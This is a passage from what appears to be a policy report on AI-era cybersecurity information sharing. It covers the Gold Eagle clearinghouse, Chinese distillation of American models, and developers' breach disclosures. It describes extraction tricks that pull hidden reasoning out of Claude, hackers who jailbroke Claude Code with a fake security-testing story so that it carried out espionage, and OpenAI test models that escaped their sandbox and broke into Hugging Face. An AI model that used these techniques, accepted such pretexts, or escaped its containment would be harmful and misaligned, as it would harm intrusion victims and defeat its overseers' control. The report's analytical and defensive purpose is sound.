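The clearinghouse could save more time in the middle of the process. Officials said a team of government and industry engineers would help fix flaws, so that team could write the patch and the volunteers would only have to review it. The clearinghouse could also use a model to search commercial products for copies of the library, then alert the company that makes the scan viewer. Few companies document the open-source code in their products. After attackers began exploiting Log4j in 2021, CISA and its partners needed months to find and fix the affected software.

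The hospital will still need help updating its computers. The American Hospital Association told its members about the launch in *White House announces Gold Eagle initiative to improve cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, but a single technician needs to know which computers to update first and when to restart them. The security tools that the order promises to rural hospitals could supply the list of computers.

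Gold Eagle would also have to decide when to tell hospitals. If it warned thousands of them before a fix existed, they could refuse scans from unknown senders for a few weeks. But one leaked email would show attackers what to look for before any hospital could fix the flaw. An early warning makes more sense if attackers are already using the flaw, because keeping it secret would no longer protect hospitals.

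### What the launch left unsettled

Reporters described the Treasury as housing and managing Gold Eagle, but SC Media reported that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations. The choice of agency could matter when two repairs need the same engineers. Treasury officials might want a flaw in banking software fixed first, while CISA might choose the one in the scan viewer.

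The administration also had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. A store of unpatched flaws, some with working demonstrations, would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. The Record reported that Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to distribute flaws without leaks at the time of the launch. They could limit the damage from a theft by storing the demonstrations separately from the reports and showing each company only the flaws in software it uses. Another concern is that section 2(d) does not bar the NSA from keeping a reported flaw for its own spying.

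Two public databases already cover software flaws. The CVE system gives each known flaw an identifying number, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity. They mostly help defenders after a flaw becomes public, while Gold Eagle works mostly before then. The clearinghouse could send flaws to the databases once patches are ready, but officials had not decided how it would work with existing federal programs. Companies also did not yet know how to join or what rules would govern the information they shared, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog.

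The 2015 Act provides the legal protection. Larkfield's report on the scan library fits the Act's definition of a security vulnerability fairly well. But a senior official said in July that "this effort is fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law. Congress has since passed only a short extension, so a company that reports a flaw today can't be sure the Act will protect its next report.

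Reporting a flaw in a company's own systems is riskier. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 Act limits what regulators can do with a report, but it doesn't protect a bank from claims over the flaw itself. The report would also show when the bank learned of the flaw, which could hurt the bank in court if the fix then took months.

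Staying out may also become awkward for banks. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, banking regulators may eventually treat participation, or at least attention to Gold Eagle's findings, as part of sound risk management. The White House memo of December 7 could make banks less afraid of their regulators.

### Criticism and results

The White House promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before". In an August article, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts thought such promises were overblown, but that they also thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first. This benefit is modest but real, since a technician with 300 pending updates and one free evening needs to know which to install first.

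Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The administration made that trust harder to earn by inviting reports before explaining how it would protect them.

The government could instead have strengthened CISA's existing disclosure program. Gold Eagle uses that program's platform, and a flaw needs the same repair whether a person or a model found it, though there are now more reports. The president's budget for the next year proposed cutting CISA by as much as $707 million and 766 jobs, according to Axios. A new clearinghouse will not do much good if too few engineers are left to check the reports.

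CISA describes Gold Eagle as a way to take in reports produced with AI's help, validate them and remove duplicates. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that Gold Eagle duplicates an existing program, because five developers' models may well report the same flaw in one week. The need to process these reports justifies adding engineers and software to the existing program, but not necessarily putting another department in charge.

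Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that policymakers were still learning which AI threats were new. Phishing with AI tools, for example, might call for new defenses and new ways of sharing information, or it might prove no different from ordinary phishing, in which case existing channels could handle much of the work.

As of early December 2026, there were no public figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle had received or how many had been fixed. The most useful figure would be the time between a developer's report and when the patch is installed, measured separately for banks and small hospitals. Without it, a large number of reports could just mean that the backlog was growing.

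### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The week before, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to largely police themselves, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026).

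The other members named in that report are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. None of the three runs an agency whose main job is helping private companies defend their networks.

Trump said the task force would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that would end in mid-February 2027. At its first official meeting, it agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's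 three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

The task force promised to engage with frontier developers throughout its work. Larkfield might use a meeting with the task force to complain that agencies' warnings arrive too late. Clayton would be a good person to hear this, because the Director of National Intelligence can settle disputes between agencies over tear lines.

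Clayton gained a third job in November, when he became acting National Cyber Director after Cairncross left. The post also gives him a say in Gold Eagle, because the Treasury must consult whoever holds it. One former CISA official thought the arrangement could concentrate more authority in the White House, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). A senior administration official replied that Clayton's roles overlap and that he intends to serve as acting director only until the Senate confirms a successor. Trump plans to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

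One person in charge of all three could settle a disagreement quickly, but he would have little time for each. The Office of the National Cyber Director has also shrunk during Trump's second term.

### The argument over CISA

CISA was missing from the announcement of the task force and from public discussion of it in the following weeks. Geller reported in November that experts warned the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA has dealt with these operators for years, so its staff are more likely than the task force's members to know, for example, that a rural hospital can't shut down the software it uses to view scans on a weekday morning.

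Part of the explanation may be Trump's personal frustration with CISA. A source told Axios that he associates the agency with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Axios linked this frustration to CISA's cuts and diminished role. The agency's leadership is also unsettled, because Trump's nominee for director, Michael LoSapio, faces opposition from both parties.

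The White House says it is taking a "whole-of-government approach" to cybersecurity. Leaving CISA out of the task force would be hard to justify on practical grounds, even though a task force that sets policy doesn't need to include every agency and CISA still has its part in Gold Eagle. CISA works to protect infrastructure, which is one of the three subjects the task force chose for its report. CISA may also be able to contribute more soon. About 400 job candidates were going through its hiring or clearance procedures in November, and it planned to hire at least 600 more people, according to Sabin.

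### Flaws and spies

A report to Gold Eagle describes a weakness in a product, and the remedy is usually a patch that helps all of the product's users. Warning a developer about spies is different from coordinating repairs, because the warning describes someone's plans for a particular company and often only an intelligence agency can provide it.

A patch can still stop a spy who relies on the flaw it repairs. But the foreign service in the earlier example was using a stolen Corvane account to reach Larkfield. The remote-support software was working as intended, so Gold Eagle would have had no flaw to fix.

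The White House promised that Gold Eagle would deliver "threat and remediation information" to defenders, which could include warnings that attackers are exploiting a flaw. However, section 2(d) covers only software flaws, and there is no public sign that Gold Eagle has warned a developer that a foreign service is targeting it. Anthropic has promised to give officials its threat intelligence reports early, but that sends information from a developer to the government.

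The Super Intelligence Force also has no announced role in passing on such warnings. Clayton could order a warning as Director of National Intelligence, but he would not need a task force to do so. Larkfield would still have to hear about the Corvane account from the NSA or the FBI.

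## The warnings about Chinese distillation of American models

Gold Eagle can do little about distillation, because a company can distill a model without exploiting a software flaw. It asks the model questions and trains its own model on the answers. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and Anthropic shared technical evidence with the authorities. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory containing some of the developers' findings, additional findings and guidance for the industry on how to respond. This exchange has the fullest public record of any between AI developers and the government.

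### From answers to training data

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to improve a version of Alibaba's Qwen, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. A team can reuse good examples without paying the original developer again.

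Developers also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic object to competitors distilling their models without permission, which their terms of service restrict.

The most valuable material is often a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before it answers. A student model trained on those steps can learn a method that works on new problems. Developers therefore try to hide the full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek tried to get around this by asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

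### Why one company sees only part of a campaign

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt in which distillers instructed Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. An ordinary business could have written it, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Distillers try to hide that pattern. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs go through resellers that open accounts under false identities. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

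Suppose a foreign lab sends nine million questions to Larkfield's model. A third go through Larkfield's own service, a third through a cloud company that offers the model, and a third through an aggregator, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. Larkfield can compare the payment cards and login addresses on its own accounts, but only the cloud company knows who is paying for its share, and the aggregator may strip out whatever identifies its users. The lab may also be questioning Google's and OpenAI's models, and Larkfield can't see those requests. Each company might notice only some busy but plausible customers.

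Anthropic said industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it confirm who was behind some of the campaigns.

### What the developers reported first

OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek had repeatedly tried to distill its models. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reported that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. Just Security reported that OpenAI also disclosed that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and had hidden behind third-party routing services.

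On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on internet addresses, the data attached to requests, and the servers involved. Some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

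Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and "relevant authorities", but it did not say which authorities or what they had received. In June, it wrote to the Senate accusing Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global.

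### The memorandum of April 23

The White House promised to share information with AI companies. On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* gives the memorandum's number as NSTM-4. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes Kratsios accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection".

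The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence about foreign distillation campaigns with American AI companies, The Next Web reported. The White House would also promote wider sharing among developers and help them detect distillation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the U.S. plan would frighten China's AI labs. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, called for specific ways to hold distillers accountable and for measures addressing their access to advanced chips. Congress was also considering penalties. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of distillers and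 authorize sanctions against them.

The agencies' public advisory came four and a half months after the memorandum. During that time, Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign Anthropic had measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. That is about nine times the total Anthropic had reported for the three labs in February. Agencies may have warned developers privately before the advisory, but no one has publicly described such a warning. Anthropic evidently didn't need a warning to notice Alibaba's campaign, because its letter to the Senate came in June.

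### What the agencies published

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026, advisory AA26-251A), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of taking "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes. The agencies considered distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

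SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) details the accusations against each company. The table compares them with what Anthropic had already reported.

| Company | Anthropic's earlier accusation | What the agencies alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges, many aimed at reasoning | Distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models; used the data to train R1 and V3 |
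| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges, aimed at coding, tool use and computer vision | Used Claude Fable 5 data for its Kimi-K3 model and GPT-4o data for Kimi-K2 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and tool use | Also targeted Gemini; tried to convince Claude Code, a programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product |
| Alibaba | About 25,000 fraudulent accounts | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's customer service and agents |
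| StepFun | Not among the labs accused in February | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 models through pools of employee accounts |
| Z.AI | Not among the labs accused in February | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

The companies connected to the models directly, went through cloud providers and aggregators, or bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that get around the American companies' geographic restrictions. In May, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab had documented resellers operating openly on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*.

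The distillers' software automatically removed identifying details from requests, looked for the cheapest access and switched to another route when a developer blocked one. Some companies also tested the quality of the answers to check whether a developer had begun to tamper with them.

The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's best-known claim, that training V3 cost $5.6 million, calling the figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies did not offer an independent estimate.

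### How much Beijing knew

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered or ran them. SecureWorld noted that the agencies gave no direct evidence of state direction and presented the government's awareness as an inference.

Public evidence makes it plausible that Beijing had some awareness of the distillation. On June 8, China's Ministry of State Security published a warning, translated as *'AI Transfer Stations'*, about the privacy risks of transfer stations. So at least one ministry knew about these resellers, though not necessarily about what Alibaba or Moonshot bought from them. In July, according to AsiaOne, US Commerce Department officials raised the collection of American models' output with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu, so Beijing almost certainly knew about it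 after that.

It is harder to show that the Chinese government directs companies to distill American models. The Reuters investigation covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but they do not tell companies to distill American models.

An intercepted conversation between an executive and an official could settle the question, but it would be too sensitive to publish. A developer reading the advisory can't tell whether "likely" rests on a secret source or on public evidence.

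### What was new

Several of the agencies' most specific details had already appeared in Anthropic's February statement, including MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours and the prompt for drawing out Claude's reasoning. The advisory and the statement also listed nearly the same skills that Moonshot had targeted. On these points, the agencies were probably repeating what Anthropic had told them or published, rather than independently confirming its account.

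The agencies' main contribution was to cover four rival developers' models in one document and link particular American models to particular Chinese ones. Anthropic could count requests to Claude, but it couldn't see which GPT, Gemini and Grok models the same labs were using. Larkfield could learn from the document that a lab attacking a competitor's coding model is likely to try Larkfield's next. In principle, the developers could have assembled much of this information themselves, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum.

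The details about routing software may also have come from the government. Larkfield can see a request arrive, but it can't see the program abroad that picked the cheapest route for it. The agencies could have learned about such programs from intelligence, from a cooperative reseller, or from Chinese companies' own patents and job postings.

The developers gave more figures than the agencies did. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave counts for most of them. It reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, over 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It named Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies had not named, but did not include StepFun.

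Anthropic also explained a technique that other developers could test for. When Claude answers a request, it returns a reference to its reasoning instead of the full text. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the original reasoning. Larkfield's engineers could try the same technique on their own model that afternoon.

The report also showed that a developer can learn things about foreign governments by accident that an intelligence agency would normally have to spy to get. Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. One customer, who Anthropic thought was likely affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data on one person in Chengdu.

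### The recommended defenses

The agencies wanted AI companies to detect suspicious activity, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. The agencies marked the advisory TLP:CLEAR, so Larkfield could give it to every engineer, and smaller developers and cloud companies could use it too. WaterISAC, the water utilities' sharing center, passed it on in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), telling members that the defenses were meant for AI developers but that utilities could ask their AI suppliers about them.

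The detection advice is that developers should look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike at the same times. A large developer probably watches for these signs already, but the list could save weeks of work for a smaller one, or for a cloud company that has never looked for distillation.

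Altering answers is more controversial. A developer might shorten the reasoning it shows a suspected distiller, or vary the style, so that the student model learns less. The agencies advised against telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. But they wanted developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that innocent customers could receive worse answers without knowing it. This is a serious risk. If a hospital runs thousands of similar questions through Larkfield's model to check a new filing system, and Larkfield mistakes it for a distiller, the hospital might blame its own software for the poor results. The secrecy also may not work for long against a real distiller, since the agencies reported that the Chinese companies test for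 such countermeasures.

The call for companies to share intelligence was the least developed part. SecureWorld noted that the agencies did not specify who would organize the sharing or what legal protection the companies would need. The 2015 Act was due to expire 22 days later, and it was unclear whether it covered patterns of account use. Larkfield could use the detection advice the same day, but its lawyers would want those questions answered before it sent OpenAI a list of suspicious customers.

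### Denials and the commercial objection

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. At the July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the April memorandum as part of a new round of American technology controls, motivated by unease about China's progress.

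Some American companies also had doubts. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The companies asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorized data collection, and to address the latter through targeted legal and commercial measures. These companies have their own interests. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more companies build models.

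The advisory's critics can argue that the agencies were protecting a few companies' business. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and the agencies' complaint about access concerns violations of the developers' terms of use. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The developers are also defending themselves against artists, authors and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out, but the NSA has not issued an advisory about those accusations.

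The NSA says better Chinese models strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Anthropic adds that a distilled model does not inherit the safeguards that stop the original from helping with hacking or biological weapons.

This answer is convincing for some of the campaigns. Anthropic reported that researchers at Z.AI, also called Zhipu, had built hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws, then used another American developer's best model to solve them. A government has good reason to care about that, but much less reason to care whether Alibaba's model became better at customer service.

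The objection also understates what the resellers did. They opened accounts with stolen credit cards and used access keys stolen from legitimate companies. That is fraud regardless of a developer's terms of service, and its victims include businesses outside the AI competition. The agencies would have a stronger case if they separated these crimes from distillation by customers who paid for their answers.

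Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The agencies support the official's view by calling distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, but outsiders can't check their evidence.

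### From October to December

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. One method stops users from changing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic also limited suspicious accounts' usage and banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

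Anthropic said its detection system had a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to accounts, a developer screening ten million could still wrongly flag up to 10,000. Anthropic also told some legitimate customers that they had to adjust software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation.

The reduction is the best evidence that anyone was better protected, but it's hard to credit the government with it. Anthropic had announced in February that it was developing such safeguards, and it has not said that the advisory or any private warning helped. The figure also covers only the harvesting from Claude that Anthropic could measure.

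The defenses appear to have hurt at least one distiller. Z.AI planned to release its next major model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by November 26. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same week, Z.AI released a smaller model that it said could match much larger ones, so the safeguards had not stopped its progress.

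The government's strongest new measure was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 and restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. The rule could make it harder to train on distilled answers, but it doesn't help developers recognize false accounts.

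As of mid-October, the government had not added the accused companies to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. Zhou reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had suggested that American companies' own defenses could reduce the need for the government to step in.

Companies acting separately may only push distillers toward the developer with the weakest defenses. Z.AI's staff gave up on extracting hacking skills from Claude Fable because its safeguards got in the way. They switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, which they judged easier to exploit. A quick warning from Anthropic could have helped that developer prepare. In September, the agencies called for an exchange of such warnings, but by early December there was no public sign that they had chosen anyone to run it.

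## Developers' reports of intrusions and state misuse, and the FBI's part

When Anthropic and OpenAI reported distillation, they were asking for help against competitors. A developer has less to gain from reporting a break-in on its own network or a foreign hacking group among its customers. American law mostly lets companies decide whether to report these, and developers have made very different decisions.

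### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. Executives told employees about the breach in April 2023, and the public learned of it from the Times in July 2024.

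OpenAI did not tell the FBI either. It considered this unnecessary because the hacker had not stolen customer or partner data, and it did not see the breach as a national security threat, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. Fortune (2024) reported that the company also did not think the hacker was connected to a foreign government.

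The lack of stolen customer data is a fair reason not to alarm customers, but it has little to do with whether to call the FBI. OpenAI's belief about the hacker's identity is an even weaker reason not to call, because a company working only from its own records is poorly placed to identify an attacker. The FBI could have checked whether the same person had attacked other companies. A needless call would have taken some staff time and perhaps led to unwelcome questions, but if OpenAI was wrong about the hacker, other developers missed an early warning.

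Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, argued internally that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign adversaries. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking information. He called the dismissal politically motivated. The company said it had nothing to do with his security concerns, according to Tom's Hardware.

OpenAI was more open about a failed attack. In October 2024, it announced that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI staff. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's defenses stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate accounts. Companies have a reason to publicize attacks they stopped, so public reports probably make their defenses look better than they are.

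### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defenses. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

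Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinating with authorities. It published its report on November 13, about two months after the discovery.

The report doesn't name the authorities or specify when Anthropic first contacted them. It also doesn't specify whether a victim was notified on the second day or the tenth. That difference could matter a great deal, because in one of Anthropic's examples Claude took two to six hours to copy a database, sort the contents by intelligence value and create a hidden account for later use.

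Anthropic had a good reason to check its findings before calling victims. Claude often exaggerated its results to the hackers and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Its recorded claim to have broken into a chemical company was therefore weak evidence that it had. But Anthropic could have called the company early and explained that the evidence was weak, and the company could have checked its own login records the same day.

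After publication, some security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators, such as server addresses, file hashes or account names. Without them, other companies couldn't search their networks for the group or test Anthropic's account of it. The complaint is reasonable. Anthropic said the hackers relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools, so there may have been few unusual files to list, but the hackers must have connected from some internet addresses. Anthropic also said it had notified industry partners, and it may have given them addresses privately, but that wouldn't have helped a small manufacturer that Anthropic didn't know was at risk.

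Anthropic could also have published more about how the hackers deceived Claude. Another developer could test the false story about security testing on its own model. Exact prompts would also help copycats, so there is a case for sending those only to other developers. Anthropic's 2026 reports on distillation were more specific.

Congress followed up on the public report. On November 26, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat and a Republican, then urged the National Cyber Director to keep coordinating with Congress and other agencies on the case. On December 17, Anthropic's Logan Graham appeared at a subcommittee hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2025).

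### Threat reports and the route to an agency

Developers now regularly publish reports of misuse. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI has since published collections of cases, covering influence campaigns and fraud as well as hacking. Google's threat intelligence group reports on state hackers' use of its Gemini models, and Microsoft covers AI in its broader reports on hacking groups.

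Anthropic's November 2025 report was about a single group, while Malpedia, an online catalog of malicious software and the groups behind it, lists 37 of Anthropic's group labels for the September 2026 report. The increase could mean that more spies and criminals are using Claude, that Anthropic is catching more of them, or that it is publishing more of what it catches.

Google and Microsoft have an advantage here because they also run email services, cloud computing and security products. If a hacker uses Gemini to write a phishing message and sends it to a Gmail address, Google may be able to see both. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the group had used Claude. It therefore needs more help from an agency or another company to find out what happened next.

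Suppose a Larkfield customer asks its model to adapt malicious code to the scheduling software of a foreign port. The finding might reach an agency like this:

1. A classifier, which is a smaller model that scans for signs of abuse, flags the conversation.
2. An investigator reads it and looks for related accounts, using payment cards and login addresses.
3. The team decides whether to ban the accounts immediately. A ban cuts the hackers off, but a few days of watching might reveal a second target.
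4. Lawyers decide what Larkfield may send, since the Stored Communications Act may keep it from volunteering the whole conversation.
5. Larkfield contacts the port and a government agency. The FBI has staff at American embassies who can pass a warning to the local police.
6. Weeks or months later, Larkfield publishes an account without the port's name.

An agency can help most if the developer alerts it before banning the attacker's account, because the agency may recognize the group and know which other ports to warn. But it would be hard to justify letting Larkfield's model keep helping an attacker so that investigators could watch. Anthropic's practice of banning attackers' accounts as it finds them is safer for the victims it knows about.

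In their reports, the developers explain the detection and the ban fairly well, but they give much less detail about which agency received a finding, how long that took and whether the agency sent anything back. Readers can't tell from the reports whether the government did anything useful with the information.

### Who told whom about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No foreign state was involved. The victim, the company responsible and the authorities all needed the same information, and they got it in an odd order:

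- **July 11 to 13:** The intrusion took place, according to Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. The company had already reported the incident to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was.
- **July 21:** OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.
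- **July 28:** Hugging Face published a 23-page account, and OpenAI added seven points to its statement, according to Fortune (2026).

Accounts conflict about what happened from July 16 to 20. People familiar with the events told Reuters that OpenAI recognized the agent as its own after reading Hugging Face's post on July 16, but that the companies did not speak until July 20. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

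The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a different sequence. He writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on July 16 without knowing that its own models had caused it, and found suspicious activity in its research systems on July 19. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that the two incidents were the same. OpenAI's statement that its security team discovered the activity internally fits this sequence better.

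In both versions, OpenAI made the connection through Hugging Face, either by reading its post or by talking to its staff. Nothing public suggests that the FBI helped. FBI agents might eventually have made the connection themselves, but Hugging Face's public post reached every AI company at once, including the one that could identify the attacker. This is a good argument for victims to publish early, even when they know very little.

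In its first post, Hugging Face described how the agent got in, which kinds of data and credentials it reached, and what users should do to protect their accounts. OpenAI did not say in its first statement what data its models had accessed, how long they had been inside or which vulnerable software they had exploited, as The Record noted in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A week later, OpenAI named the software as Artifactory, a package-storage product. The delay in naming it was defensible because the maker was still working on a fix.

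The disclosures took longer to reach customers of some other affected companies. OpenAI wrote on July 28 that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It did not name the services but said it would notify their owners directly. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, a cloud company in New York, was also affected, but that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named it in the accounts published that day. Modal's chief technology officer said the breach had not involved a flaw in its systems.

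An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reported that the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing. Neither account gives the date when OpenAI first contacted the authorities, so it is unclear whether any agency knew before the public did.

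### What the FBI does

The FBI takes reports from companies and warns them when it finds that someone has attacked them. A 2016 presidential directive made it the lead agency for investigating major cyber incidents and gave CISA's predecessor the job of helping victims protect and repair their systems. Companies can report to an FBI field office or through the FBI's online complaint center.

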